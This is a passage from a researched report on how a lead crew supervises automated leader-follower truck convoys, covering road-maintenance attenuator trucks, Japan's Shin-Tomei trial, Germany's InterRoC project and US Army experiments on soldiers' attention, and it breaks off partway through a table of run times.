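In March and April 2019, engineers tested Missouri's system in Fort Walton Beach, Florida, and Sedalia, Missouri, on roads with little or no traffic. Of the 31 test cases, 23 produced measurements: five on lost communications, seven on following, three on obstacles and eight on emergencies. In one test, a technician pulled a traffic barrel into the lane after the leader had passed, to see whether the follower would stop. In another, the engineers cut the satellite signal to the follower, which had to stay within six inches (15 centimetres) of its path for 45 seconds.

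Hu and Tang reported that the system worked as expected and behaved consistently when the engineers repeated a test. But they ran each measured test only three times, and three successes out of three are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 63 percent. The measured tests also left out the supervisor's hardest task, noticing that the truck should stop. A technician pressed the emergency button on cue, so the tests measured how fast the truck stops after someone presses the button, but not how long an operator takes to notice the need.

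**Following distance**

Hu and Tang used the test data to work out how a lead driver should handle two trucks at once. Their first model gives the shortest safe distance from the leader to the vehicle ahead of it (s₁) and from the follower to the leader (s₂):

s₁ = vτ + v² ÷ 2a

s₂ = v² ÷ 2a + ε

Here v is the convoy's speed, τ is the driver's reaction time (2.5 seconds), and a is the trucks' braking rate (12.4 feet per second squared). The follower has no reaction time in the model because its computer brakes at once. It does not hold its gap perfectly, however, so Hu and Tang added an error ε of 6 feet, the 95th percentile of the gap errors in the tests. At 15 mph, or 22 feet a second, the formulas give

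s₁ = 22 × 2.5 + 22² ÷ 24.8 = 74.5 feet

s₂ = 22² ÷ 24.8 + 6 = 25.5 feet

Hu and Tang recommended at least 75 feet for the leader and 30 feet for the follower (23 and 9 metres).

The second figure looks too low. The model uses the braking rate from the hardest of six emergency stops and predicts that a truck at 15 mph stops in 19.5 feet. But in the three tests at that speed, the truck took 27, 31 and 37 feet to stop, probably because the brakes take a moment to engage. If the 6-foot error is added to the longest of those stops, the follower would need 43 feet.

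In practice, the gap depends on how far the truck would roll forward if a car hit it from behind, because it must not roll into the workers it is protecting. The Colorado Department of Transportation toolkit therefore specifies a gap of at least 100 feet (30 metres) on roads with a speed limit below 45 mph, and at least 172 feet (52 metres) where the limit is above 55 mph.

**Changing lanes**

Hu and Tang add up three periods to get t, the shortest gap in traffic, in seconds, that lets both trucks change lanes:

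t = (τ + v ÷ a) + G ÷ v + (τ + u ÷ b)

The first bracket is the time the leader needs to react and stop if the vehicle ahead of it stops. G is the distance between the two trucks, so G ÷ v is how long the follower takes to reach the place where the leader changed lanes. The last bracket is the time the next car in the new lane needs to react and stop. Its speed is u, and its braking rate is b (14.8 feet per second squared).

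Take a convoy at 10 mph (14.7 feet a second) with a 100-foot gap, beside traffic moving at 70 mph (102.7 feet a second):

t = (2.5 + 14.7 ÷ 12.4) + 100 ÷ 14.7 + (2.5 + 102.7 ÷ 14.8) = 3.7 + 6.8 + 9.4 = 19.9 seconds

With 200 feet between the trucks, it comes to almost 27 seconds. The Colorado toolkit cites later simulations that gave 30 to 32 seconds for a convoy at 10 mph.

At 70 mph, a 20-second gap is more than 2,000 feet (about 625 metres) of empty lane, most of it behind the follower, where the lead driver sees worst. If 200 vehicles an hour pass at random in the new lane, about one gap in three is longer than 20 seconds. At 1,000 an hour, it is about one in 260, or roughly four an hour. This is a good reason to keep these convoys on quiet roads. Colorado began with roads that carry up to 2,500 vehicles a day and later raised the limit to 5,000. On busier roads, Hu and Tang suggest that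 cones or flaggers could hold the traffic back. California's crews practise another way of pulling out from the shoulder, with the follower entering the lane first so that it can shield the leader.

**Clearing a junction**

The time for both trucks to cross a junction is the total distance divided by the speed:

t = (L + G + 2K) ÷ v

L is the width of the road the trucks cross (48 feet for four lanes), and K is the length of each truck (40 feet). At 10 mph with a 100-foot gap, crossing takes 15.5 seconds (228 feet ÷ 14.7 feet per second). With a 200-foot gap it takes 22.4 seconds, although Hu and Tang give 25 in their conclusion. A left turn takes almost exactly as long.

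If the lead driver enters an intersection near the end of a green light, the follower will get stuck at the red. The leader then has to wait beyond the intersection, and other vehicles can turn into the gap between the trucks. The driver therefore has to judge whether both trucks can cross on the same green, or decide in advance to pause the follower and bring it across separately. Even when the trucks cross together, a fault can stop the follower halfway. Tian and colleagues include a picture of Indiana's follower standing in the middle of an intersection.

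### How passing drivers respond

Many of the events that a lead crew has to catch begin with other people's driving. In *A Simulation Study of Passing Drivers' Responses to the Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) put 16 drivers aged 23 to 45 in a driving simulator and tracked their eyes. The simulated road was a stretch of Interstate 90 in New York with a 65 mph limit. A two-truck convoy traveled ahead in the right-hand lane at up to 15 mph, with about 100 feet between the trucks. The researchers didn't mention the convoy to the drivers. They told the drivers to drive normally and leave at the next rest area, which gave the drivers a reason to return to the right-hand lane soon after passing. Each drove once in light traffic and once in heavy traffic.

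Drivers began to pay attention to the follower when they were 400 to 500 feet behind it. The median distance at which they started to change lanes was 267 feet (81 metres) in light traffic and 390 feet (119 metres) in heavy traffic. They braked 49 times, nine times harshly, and six of those nine were 100 to 300 feet behind the follower.

A car doing 65 mph closes on a truck doing 15 mph at 73 feet per second, so it closes a 267-foot gap in 3.6 seconds. Some attentive drivers stay in the lane until they are that close, so an operator watching the rear camera has hardly any time to tell them apart from a driver looking at a phone. Stopping the unmanned truck would not help. The most the operator can do is radio a warning to any workers on the ground.

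Cutting in differs because the crew may be able to slow down or stop in response. No one in the study drove between the trucks, but in a questionnaire afterwards only four of the 16 participants showed that they knew they should not. None realised that the follower had no driver. Even if every pass is treated as independent, 31 passes without a cut-in are compatible with a true rate of up to 9 percent. If only one driver in a hundred cut in, a convoy overtaken by 200 vehicles an hour would have two cut-ins an hour.

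Driving the trucks closer together would discourage other vehicles from cutting in, but the roll-forward distance limits how close they can be, and some jobs, such as line painting, need an even longer gap. Li and colleagues recommend clearer warning signs, which would require no attention from the operator.

### Where the trucks work and what has gone wrong

Colorado was the only state operating one of these trucks in 2018. In 2021, five other states were testing or using them, according to Construction Equipment Guide, and 14 states were sharing research through a joint fund. Roads & Bridges' *Colorado Deploys Self-Driving Crash Trucks to Protect Highway Workers* reports that Colorado was using three in autumn 2025, all for line painting, and wanted to use them for mowing, sweeping and pothole patching too. Oklahoma has bought a system, Wisconsin leased one for a week's trial, and Pennsylvania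 was starting an evaluation. Besides Colorado, only California has a detailed record of recent use. Caltrans' *Field Trials of the Intelligent Truck-Mounted Attenuator* (2026) describes a further round of trials, due to run until June 2028, with a new portable system and more varied traffic.

Other states found limits. MnDOT's *ATMA Project Summary* (2025) concluded that Minnesota's first-generation equipment was not reliable enough to run without a safety driver. Some of Florida's tests failed because the follower drifted off its path or could not get round a roundabout, and Tennessee advised against using the system for stop-and-go work. Indiana found that the system would not follow a crack-sealing crew at about 1 mph, and calculated that it would cost more than it saved in crashes. North Dakota used a federal grant of $241,687 to convert a single truck, according to Equipment World's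 *North Dakota DOT to Deploy Its First Driverless Crash Truck* (2021).

Torick and colleagues give the fullest account of faults. California's trucks began work on public roads in May 2023 with a safety rider in the follower. In March 2024, state officials approved moving the rider to the leader, and the follower first worked without a rider that August.

| Period | Fault | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
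| August 2023 | Dust and a dirty lidar lens probably caused false obstacle stops | The lead crew cleared the stops, and cleaning the lens ended them |
| August–September 2023 | The lidar took dips in the road for obstacles, and the truck would not move on | Engineers tilted the sensor upwards |
| Trials with a rider | The follower drifted under an overpass on a curve | The rider stopped it and drove it out by hand |
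| November 2023 | The truck braked and shut down during start-up | Engineers talked the operator through a reset from a distance |
| December 2023 | The satellite receiver's card failed | The supplier replaced it in January |
| March–June 2024 | The brake pedal did not always release | Operators cleared the fault at first, and the supplier fixed it at the second attempt |
| September 2024 | One of the radios between the trucks failed | Operators reported odd behaviour, and engineers replaced the radio two weeks later |
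| June 2025 | A lidar upgrade caused false detections and more drift when satellite positioning was unavailable | Engineers retuned it over two days |

The lead crew could clear false stops from their seats, but they needed an engineer for most of the other faults. The overpass incident matters most for supervision because the truck was moving and drifting off its path, and the person who caught it was riding inside. Without a rider, the operator in the lead vehicle would have had to notice the drift on a screen or in a mirror, on a bend, and press the yellow button in time. Someone would then have had to walk back along the freeway and climb into the truck to drive it out, exposing them to the traffic danger the system is meant to eliminate. California responded by avoiding that stretch of road in later trials.

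The trucks covered more than 650 miles (1,050 kilometres) in 110 hours without an incident that the crew could not recover from, and the report records no crash into the follower. If such incidents happen at random, 110 hours without one shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that they are more than about 37 hours apart on average. A rider was aboard for part of that time, so the total is weaker evidence about supervision from the leader. The report gives no count of automatic stops, so it doesn't show how often an operator had to act.

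Tian and colleagues report that over five weeks of trials in Indiana, the system's status was "normal operation" 96.62 percent of the time. It was in some other status for about two minutes of every hour, which a supervisor with no other duties could mostly manage. The main technical problem was that automatic driving sometimes disengaged when the truck lost its satellite signal, for example under a bridge.

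Workers in both states liked the trucks. In California's survey, most operators felt comfortable after four to ten uses, although setup took 10 to 15 minutes longer than with an ordinary truck. In Indiana, workers who had spent more time with the system trusted it more. Growing trust makes the trucks easier to introduce, but it can also lead to complacency.

### One slow follower and nine fast ones

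The road agencies have made supervision about as easy as it can be by running one follower at low speed in light traffic, with a person whose only job is to watch. The Army's goal was nine followers on a supply run. The Missouri formulas also work for that case if the gap and truck length are counted once for each extra follower. The table compares a road crew's convoy at 10 mph with a 100-foot gap to an Army-sized one at 40 mph (64 kilometres an hour) with 164-foot (50-metre) gaps, assuming the same trucks and brakes for both.

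| | One follower at 10 mph | Nine followers at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the convoy | 180 feet | 1,876 feet |
| Time to clear a four-lane junction | 15.5 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Gap needed to change lanes beside 70 mph traffic | 20 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Distance a truck travels in a five-second response | 73 feet, less than the gap | 293 feet, nearly twice the gap |
| Time for a truck steering one degree off course to drift 0.6 metres | 7.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
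| Share of the time that at least one follower is not working normally, at Indiana's rate | 3.4 percent | 27 percent |

The last row assumes that the followers fail independently. Under a bridge or in a dust cloud, several would fail together, so the crew would face fewer incidents but have more trucks to deal with in each. The junction and lane-change figures matter less for the Army's convoys, which it meant to use away from civilian traffic.

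Stopping is also less of a problem for a road crew than for a supply convoy, because a stopped attenuator truck still shields whatever is just ahead of it.

Drift is much harder to catch when a convoy is both faster and longer. At 10 mph, an operator who looks at the single follower every few seconds has a fair chance of seeing it wander before it leaves the lane. With nine followers and two seconds spent on each, the operator sees each truck only once every 18 seconds, which is far too seldom to catch the same drift in time at 40 mph.

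## Convoys with empty following trucks on public roads in Japan and Germany

In 2021, Japan's government ran trucks with empty driver's seats among ordinary cars on an expressway. This was harder than running road-maintenance followers at about 10 mph or keeping followers away from civilian traffic, as the US Army planned. The German armed forces now want convoys with a driver only in the first truck, on public roads as well as off-road. In ordinary traffic, much of the supervisor's extra work comes from people outside the convoy, who may drive into it, merge alongside it or run into a stopped truck.

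### The Shin-Tomei trial

Japan is short of truck drivers, and its drivers are ageing. In 2019, the transport ministry (MLIT) announced road tests of a convoy system, at first with a driver in every truck (*高速道路における後続車無人システム(後続車有人状態)を用いたトラックの隊列走行の公道実証を開始します*). The transport and economy ministries wanted to run convoys with no one in the following trucks in 2020 and to see a commercial service as early as 2022.

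They reached the first goal on 22 February 2021. According to MLIT's *高速道路におけるトラックの後続車無人隊列走行技術を実現しました* (2021), three heavy trucks drove a 15-kilometre stretch of the Shin-Tomei expressway at 80 km/h (50 mph), about 9 metres apart. A person drove the first truck. The driver's seats of the other two were empty, but an experienced safety rider sat in the passenger seat of each.

Most of the detail comes from *令和2年度「高度な自動走行・MaaS等の社会実装に向けた研究開発・実証事業」* (2021), the final report by Toyota Tsusho, the trading company that ran the project for the ministries. Each rider had a switch that stopped the followers, and would have taken over the driver's duties if a truck had halted in a lane open to traffic. The trucks travelled in a procession of seven vehicles, with a support car in front and another support car and two expressway patrol cars behind. When the procession changed lanes, the first patrol car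 moved over, and the other vehicles then moved across in front of it.

Half an hour before each session, another truck drove the route to look for debris and roadworks. An observer at an interchange counted the cars coming through the toll gate and radioed the leading support car. Other observers in the service areas watched the guardrails on the driver's side, which the riders could not see well, and could radio a rider to stop the trucks.

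The convoy made two round trips, about 60 kilometres in all, without a system fault. At least seven people travelled in the procession to move three trucks that normally need three drivers. That was sensible for a first run, but the lead driver had far more help than a commercial driver would get. Sixty kilometres is also too short to show how rare faults are.

The project's trucks had driven about 32,500 kilometres since June 2020 without an accident, but almost always with people in the driver's seats. The following trucks ran with nobody aboard only on a test track, in November 2020, while officials watched from a bus alongside.

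### The lead driver's job

At 80 km/h, a truck covers 9 metres in 0.4 seconds. No driver can react that fast, so the lead truck transmits every press of its accelerator or brake pedal to the followers by radio. The followers steer themselves, mainly by tracking the truck ahead with lidar and stereo cameras. Toyota Tsusho calculated that a follower had 0.35 metres to spare within its lane if the leader was 0.25 metres off centre. In the tests before the trial, the largest sideways error on the open expressway was 0.34 metres, just within that limit.

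The lead driver's main concern was therefore the traffic. The convoy was about 60 metres long, too long to see past in ordinary mirrors. Monitors above the windscreen showed the view from cameras on the second truck, and radars scanned the area behind. If a lane change looked unsafe, the system sounded an alarm and displayed a message. Another screen showed the state of the convoy and, after a failure, which part had failed.

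After a minor fault, the convoy slowed automatically but kept going. If the fault cleared, the driver accelerated again, and if it got worse, the driver could steer the convoy onto the shoulder. When following was no longer possible, the followers performed what engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre, braking to a halt, and could not resume automatic driving. The driver could also trigger this manoeuvre with a switch if the mirrors or screen showed a danger the system had missed. This put the driver on the loop, with the power to order a stop but not to cancel one.

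The lead driver also had to help the followers find their way. In the tight curves of service areas, lidar and cameras could not track the truck ahead, so the followers relied on satellite positioning, with magnets in the road as a backup. The magnets worked only if the sensors under the leader's front and rear also passed over them. Engineers gave the driver a row of lights showing how far the truck was from the magnets, but drivers still missed some on sharp bends. Toyota Tsusho concluded that the leader should steer itself on those bends.

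To assess the stress of leading a convoy, researchers recorded the heartbeats and skin temperature of three lead drivers over three days in October 2020. Each led a convoy for most of the day and then drove a single truck over the same route. One driver, who had led a convoy on only six earlier days, was more tense with the convoy than alone. The other two, who had been driving in the tests since the previous year, showed no clear difference. Averaged over the three, skin temperature suggested more tension in the convoy, but the main heartbeat measures did not. The single-truck drives always came last, so the drivers may have relaxed as the day went on. The study measured strain, not whether drivers would notice a fault in time.

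### Cars in the gaps

The trucks drove so close together partly to stop cars from cutting in. The same project had tested convoys with a driver in every truck and gaps of about 35 metres. Over roughly 5,400 kilometres, other vehicles cut into those convoys 222 times, or once every 24 kilometres. With gaps of under 10 metres, Toyota Tsusho recorded five near misses in about 32,000 kilometres, or one every 6,500 kilometres or so. Near misses included both cut-ins and failed attempts to cut in. The two counts are not strictly comparable, and some of the roads in the 35-metre tests had more junctions and shorter slip roads, but a difference of more than 200-fold is hard to explain without the shorter gaps.

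Large lettering on the trucks also warned motorists that cutting in was dangerous. Interviewers at service areas found 449 people who had come across the convoy, and one of them reported driving between the trucks. But drivers who need to reach an exit have a strong reason to cut in. In one near miss, a car started to move into the convoy about 1.5 kilometres before a service area, probably to reach the exit, and then gave up.

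If a car cuts in, the system measures the distance between the car and the follower behind it. If the distance is large enough, the convoy slows until the car leaves, and the lead driver then speeds up again. Otherwise, the followers stop. A short gap between trucks therefore makes cut-ins much rarer, but makes each one more likely to leave an empty truck stopped on an expressway.

### Merging at ramps

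Toyota Tsusho described merging as the biggest problem that the system could not solve alone, because it depends on what other drivers do. Between September 2020 and February 2021, convoys joined the expressway 827 times at the two ramps under study. In 345 of those merges, traffic already on the road changed lanes beforehand to make room, helped by electronic signs announcing three trucks in a row. In 38 merges, or about one in 22, traffic did not make room, and the convoy or the other vehicle sometimes had to change speed. A lead driver who merges six times a day would face this roughly every four days, which is often enough to stay in practice.

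Traffic merging alongside a convoy caused less trouble. At one interchange, 152 vehicles did this. Of these, 66 went in front of the convoy and 86 went behind it, so none came between the trucks.

On a longer route with more interchanges and shorter slip roads, the drivers sometimes broke up the convoy to avoid danger. They could do this because each truck had a driver on board to take the wheel. When nobody is in the following trucks, the lead driver has to get all the trucks through together.

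Longer convoys would make this harder. Other tests in the project suggested that a large truck needs an acceleration lane of 200 to 300 metres. Ten 12-metre trucks with 9-metre gaps would stretch for

10 × 12 m + 9 × 9 m = 201 m

so when the leader reached the end of a 200-metre lane, the last truck would only just be entering it.

In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator of a motorway where automated trucks travelled in groups of two or three. Each person drove in traffic with four different shares of automated trucks, from 20 to 80 percent. As the share rose, the time drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent of their following time.

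The drivers had not become more cautious. They kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level, and they spent 48 percent of their following time behind a truck at the highest level, compared with 8 percent at the lowest. Reserving a lane for automated vehicles had no detectable effect on the drivers' gaps, wherever the lane began or ended. These results describe the gaps drivers leave behind a truck, so they do not show how often drivers would cut into a convoy.

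### A stopped follower in a live lane

Toyota Tsusho recognised that stopping immediately on an expressway could be dangerous, so minor faults only slowed the convoy. The convoy also could not always pull onto the shoulder, which was narrowed for about a kilometre of the route. At 80 km/h, the convoy took 45 seconds to pass that stretch.

A week before the trial, the crews and the expressway company rehearsed what to do if a serious fault stopped the trucks on the carriageway. They had patrol cars behind the convoy and a rider in each following truck, but a commercial lead driver would have neither. In a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 17 would come up behind the stopped truck in the first minute, while the driver was still looking for a safe place to pull over. The driver could call for help and switch on warning lights, but could not shield the truck or move it without walking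 back along the expressway.

### Who counted as the driver

The lead truck's driver was legally also the driver of the two following trucks. The project treated the convoy as "electronic towing", with a radio link in place of a metal coupling. Toyota Tsusho therefore described the three trucks as counting as one vehicle, which has one driver. The safety riders were a backup. The trial also needed a road-use permit from the local police, and the trucks had to meet the transport ministry's technical requirements for electronic towing.

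This rule makes clear who is responsible and gives the lead driver a good reason to check the monitors before changing lanes. But a follower, unlike an ordinary trailer, can steer itself out of its lane if a sensor fails. The lead driver would then be the legal driver of a truck that went wrong too quickly for anyone to respond. In that case it would be fairer to hold the maker or the operator responsible as well. Watanabe (2021) reported in *Current Situations on High Capacity Transport and Truck Platooning in Japan* that the legal and commercial questions about unmanned followers were still under discussion that year.

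### From convoys to self-driving trucks

The ministries concluded that they had achieved the technology, but not that a service was ready, and their plans no longer included the 2022 target. In its announcement of the trial, MLIT gave the next aim as Level 4 trucks on expressways from fiscal 2025. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions without needing a person to take over. This level belongs to a different scale from the ten levels of Parasuraman and colleagues.

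Japan's truck makers had meanwhile planned to sell a more modest system for convoys with a driver in every truck. It combined lane-keeping with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead.

In the successor project, a plan from AIST, a national research institute, reused the earlier convoy technology in Level 4 test trucks and included ways to form and break up convoys more flexibly. It also called for an operations management system that would use road information. This moved towards managing trucks from outside the convoy, as a control room would, but the plan did not yet commit to leaving them empty, since it also set out to define what a crew member on board should do. One advantage of a self-driving truck is that it can leave alone, whereas a convoy saves drivers only when several trucks are going the same way at the same time.

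In November 2024, UD Trucks (2024) and its partners announced tests of such trucks on the Shin-Tomei, with regular use on expressways planned from fiscal 2026. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway* (2025), the trucks were to have priority in one lane between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. from March 2025. These hours are consistent with the convoy project's finding that fewer vehicles cut in on its trucks at ramps late at night.

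### InterRoC and the electronic drawbar

Germany is still pursuing convoys through InterRoC (Interoperable Robotic Convoy), a research project of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. SPARTANAT's *Research project InterRoC* (2022) describes its first stage, in which the arms maker Rheinmetall equipped two of its HX2 trucks. Shephard Media reported that a mixed convoy of five Rheinmetall and American Oshkosh trucks ran in leader-follower mode that autumn during two weeks of tests at Grafenwöhr, a US Army training area in Bavaria. The tests showed that trucks from different makers could work together, but the training area had no commuter traffic, so they did not show how a convoy would affect drivers trying to reach an exit.

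On 16 June 2026, the Bundeswehr commissioned two more companies, Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck, to develop and test unmanned convoys. Großwald's *Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck Join the Bundeswehr's InterRoC Convoy Project* reports that Quantum Systems will fit its automation kit to Mercedes-Benz Arocs trucks. The partners aim to have the convoys certified for the road by 2027, though some coverage wrongly gives that as the year they will enter service. Certification would allow the Bundeswehr to introduce the convoys but would not commit it to a date. The partners have not disclosed how many vehicles they will use, so the follower ratio is unknown.

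A drawbar is the rigid bar that couples a trailer to a truck. InterRoC's "electronic drawbar" replaces it with a data link, through which one crewed truck guides several unmanned trucks that follow automatically or under remote control. Unlike a trailer on a steel drawbar, a following truck has to cope with cars cutting in ahead of it and with losing its link to the lead truck if the electronics fail.

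Each following truck also needs to understand the road for itself. Auto24's *Європа на порозі нового покоління роботизації військової логістики* (2026) reports that the trucks must recognise signs, other road users and possible threats. This is essential on ordinary roads, because a traffic light can let the leader through and stop the followers. Until they catch up, the followers have no leader to track, and the crew is supervising trucks it can't see.

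The driver in the first truck will be the only driver in the convoy. Auto24 adds that the convoy commander will use the same software to oversee the trucks and reconnaissance drones, which look for threats along the route. A drone could help a supervisor, for example by showing a stopped follower that can't be seen from the cab. But watching its pictures would also take the commander's attention off the trucks, most likely when the convoy was approaching something dangerous.

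European Security & Defence's *Quantum Systems and Daimler Truck Build Autonomous Convoys* (2026) quotes Hendrik Kramer of Quantum Systems, who said that the Bundeswehr needs logistics that work with few personnel. In 2025, the company delivered what it calls Europe's first autonomous truck certified by TÜV, a German inspection body. For a convoy, certifiers will also have to consider what happens when a car cuts in or a following truck stops in a traffic lane, and how much of the response they can leave to one crew.

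Who counts as the driver of a following truck in Germany will depend on how the authorities certify it. If they treat the following trucks as trailers, the lead driver will be responsible for all of them, as in Japan. If they approve each one as an automated vehicle, some of the responsibility could shift to its operator or to the commander supervising it.

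## Field experiments on soldiers who supervise automated driving

One argument for automated convoys is that a soldier who does not have to drive can look for bombs, talk on the radio or supervise more vehicles. The US military tested this idea with soldiers and real vehicles in three projects from 2007 onwards. In the first, soldiers rode in trucks that followed automatically, and reportedly found 25 percent more mock roadside bombs than when they drove. In the second, soldiers supervised a robot vehicle from another vehicle. They still had to steer it for about half the run, and they answered questions about it no better than when they drove it by remote control the whole way. The third project put one operator in charge of several unmanned cargo trucks.

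### Convoy Active Safety Technologies

Convoy Active Safety Technologies (CAST) was an Army kit that let a truck follow the one ahead while its driver sat behind the wheel without steering. Magnuson reported in *Robo-convoy*, from Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia, that the Army wanted the kit to cost less than $20,000 per truck. The kit was meant mainly to let the drivers of following trucks scan the roadside for bombs, and secondarily to reduce fatigue.

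The control box had four buttons (on, off, leader and follower) and a light. Green meant high confidence that the trucks were in contact, amber meant caution, and red meant that the driver should take the wheel. The box could also squeal, and the engineers were considering a spoken warning instead. Jean adds in *Army, Marine Corps in pursuit of robotic convoy systems* that a soldier could press a red button to take control, for example if an attacker drove into the line of trucks.

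The Army planned two experiments with the system, one at Fort A.P. Hill in autumn 2007 and one at the Nevada Automotive Test Center in autumn 2008. In both, the researchers planned to compare automatic following with manual driving, and to record physiological effects on the drivers and the trucks' performance.

For Nevada, they also planned to add a follower that the Air Force had developed. *AF researchers develop robotic package to protect convoys* (Cooper, 2009) describes a cable that ran from the follower to the leader's towing hitch and unwound from a spool as the leader pulled away. A computer in the follower measured the cable's length and angle to work out where the leader was, stored the positions, and used them to steer, accelerate and brake. The Air Force had tested the system with people inside the follower to check that the truck responded properly.

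### Where the 25 percent figure comes from

The best-known result is that soldiers spotted 25 percent more hidden bombs when using CAST than when driving the trucks themselves. Jean took the figure from James Lowrie, director of autonomous systems at Lockheed Martin, which was then developing the kit. Lowrie described an Army Research Laboratory experiment in which soldiers went through the scenarios twice, first driving and then using CAST. He said they also saw the bombs from further away with CAST, and that they had no rear-end collisions.

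Others broadened the claim as they repeated it. In a press release about a new version of the system, Lockheed Martin (2010) wrote that CAST let soldiers "respond to 25 percent more hostile threats". The original claim was about seeing mock bombs, but responding to a hostile threat also requires a soldier to judge the danger and act on it. Overdrive's *U.S. Army's self-driving truck a long way from the action* reported the figure as a better rate of "accuracy or detection" and referred readers to a defence magazine.

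None of these press and company accounts can be traced to a published count of bombs hidden and bombs found. The figure can be traced only to Lowrie, whose company was developing the system. If the measurements were published, the most likely source is *Evaluation of semi-autonomous convoy driving* by Davis, Animashaun and colleagues (2008), whose co-author Edward Schoenherr managed the Army's work on the system. Lockheed Martin's release does not cite that paper or any other.

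Cooper gives a second account of what seems to be the same kind of test, from Brian Skibba, who led the Air Force group's robotics research. Skibba said that people looked for cones along a course, first while driving the following vehicles by hand and then while the vehicles drove themselves, and that they spotted cones more effectively when they were not driving. He gave no percentage, and he called the participants researchers, while Lowrie called them soldiers. A researcher who helped to build the system may trust it more than a soldier would, or may know where the cones are. Cooper writes of the Nevada experiment as still to come, so the cone test was probably the one in Virginia or an earlier trial.

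### How much the figure shows

It is plausible that people find more bombs when they don't have to steer, but a 25 percent improvement could mean very different results. Out of 20 bombs, a soldier might find five instead of four and still miss 15, or find 20 instead of 16 and miss none.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many bombs there were. Suppose soldiers found 16 of 40 while driving and 20 of 40 with CAST. The improvement is 10 percentage points, but if each bomb counts as an independent test, the 95 percent margin of error is about 22 points, so chance could easily produce that difference. With ten times as many bombs, 160 of 400 against 200 of 400, the margin shrinks to about 7 points, and the improvement would be hard to attribute to chance. Neither Lowrie's account nor the press release gives the number of bombs or soldiers.

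The order of the runs is another problem. In both accounts, people drove by hand first and used the automation second. If the course was the same, they may have found more the second time because they remembered where to look. Researchers usually control for this by having half the participants start with each condition. The Army's researchers may have done so, but neither account mentions it.

The accounts also leave out false alarms. A soldier with free time may report every pile of rubbish, and so find more bombs but also stop the convoy more often for nothing. A higher count of correct detections could therefore mean that soldiers are better at spotting bombs or just that they are more willing to report anything suspicious.

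Even less evidence supports a claim about fatigue. The researchers planned to record physiological effects in both experiments, but the accounts that include the 25 percent figure give no physiological results.

### Whose attention the automation frees

A CAST driver could look at the roadside because the truck steered itself, but the driver also had to be ready to take over and could not check the truck while looking away. At 30 miles an hour (48 kilometres an hour), a soldier who needs three seconds to look up, understand the red light and take hold of the wheel has travelled another 40 metres. The squeal shortens this delay, but only for faults that the system detects. If the system follows the wrong path without detecting a fault, the light stays green. The detection figure measures what drivers gained by looking at the roadside, but not what they may have missed in the truck.

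In a leader-follower convoy with uncrewed followers, there is also no driver in the second truck to free. The convoy has one fewer soldier keeping watch, and the lead crew have more to watch. CAST therefore supports a claim about drivers who remain in following trucks, but provides little evidence about a lead crew.

A more recent simulation shows this difference more clearly. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, put 240 people into teams of six, with a driver and a lookout in each of three simulated vehicles. The teams searched for target vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists during four 16-minute drives. In one drive, all three vehicles drove themselves, but the drivers had to be ready to take back control. In another, the drivers drove manually without assistance. Afterwards, everyone rated their workload on an updated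 version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Drivers, manual driving | Drivers, automated driving | Lookouts, manual driving | Lookouts, automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 52 | 46 | 64 | 64 |
| Effort | 50 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| Demand of monitoring their own performance | 58 | 39 | 56 | 56 |

Automation reduced the workload that drivers reported, but not the workload reported by lookouts, who were already searching for targets without it. Only three of the 240 participants had served in the military, and the ratings measured how hard people felt they were working, not how many targets they found. But the lookout's role is closer than the driver's to that of a truck commander, who was not driving before automation either.

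CAST later became part of a larger kit, the Autonomous Mobility Applique System. Lockheed Martin (2012) wrote that it would "let soldiers be soldiers instead of being drivers". According to Microwaves & RF's *Autonomous vehicle system cuts convoy fatigue*, soldiers and company staff drove the system more than 55,000 miles (88,500 kilometres) at Fort Leonard Wood and Fort Bliss over several months. Kathryn Hasse, a Lockheed Martin director, said that soldiers had been very positive about how it freed them from driving. This long test of the automation adds only the soldiers' opinion, as relayed by the manufacturer, to the evidence on attention. An experiment at Fort Bliss several years earlier had found that soldiers' opinions and performance could differ.

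### The Fort Bliss course

Thirteen soldiers took turns controlling a small four-wheeled robot vehicle from inside a moving Stryker in September 2008. Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues describe the experiment in full in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*. A safety driver drove the Stryker, so the soldier at the workstation in the back was responsible only for the robot. The workstation showed a map and the picture from the robot's camera.

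The robot had to cover about 3.3 kilometres of desert road among overgrown dunes, at no more than 16 kilometres an hour. Its planned route appeared on the soldier's map. Alban and colleagues put barrels and traffic cones on the route. The robot's laser sensor could detect the barrels, so the robot could go around them by itself. The cones were too short for the sensor to detect, and the planned route went straight through them, so the soldier had to notice each one on the screen and keep the robot from hitting it. The cones formed a narrow passage in one place and stood 15 metres apart in another, where the robot had to weave between them.

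There were ten planned manoeuvres, including a tight corner and a stretch parallel to the route. On each run the soldier also received an order to leave the route, drive the robot to a sign, read it and come back.

Each soldier completed the course six times, twice in each of three modes:

- **Remote driving.** The soldier steered with a joystick and worked the accelerator and brake for the whole run.
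- **Autonomy with remote driving as backup.** The robot drove itself along the route. At an obstacle, the soldier switched it to remote driving, steered it through and then switched it back.
- **Autonomy with an adjustable waypoint.** The robot also drove itself, but at an obstacle the soldier moved a target point from side to side, between 20 and 60 metres ahead of the robot. The robot kept choosing its own path to that point and could still avoid any obstacle it detected. Alban and colleagues compared the point to a carrot on a stick.

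The new technology, the waypoint, was supposed to let a soldier correct the robot without stopping it or taking over every movement.

### Less steering, but a slower run

Autonomy made the runs much slower. The third row of the table shows the length of each run multiplied by the share of it that the soldier spent in control. This assumes that the published shares apply to the whole run.

| | Remote driving | Autonomy, remote driving as backup | Autonomy, adjustable waypoint |
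|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 16.7 minutes | 23.8 minutes | 24.5 minutes |
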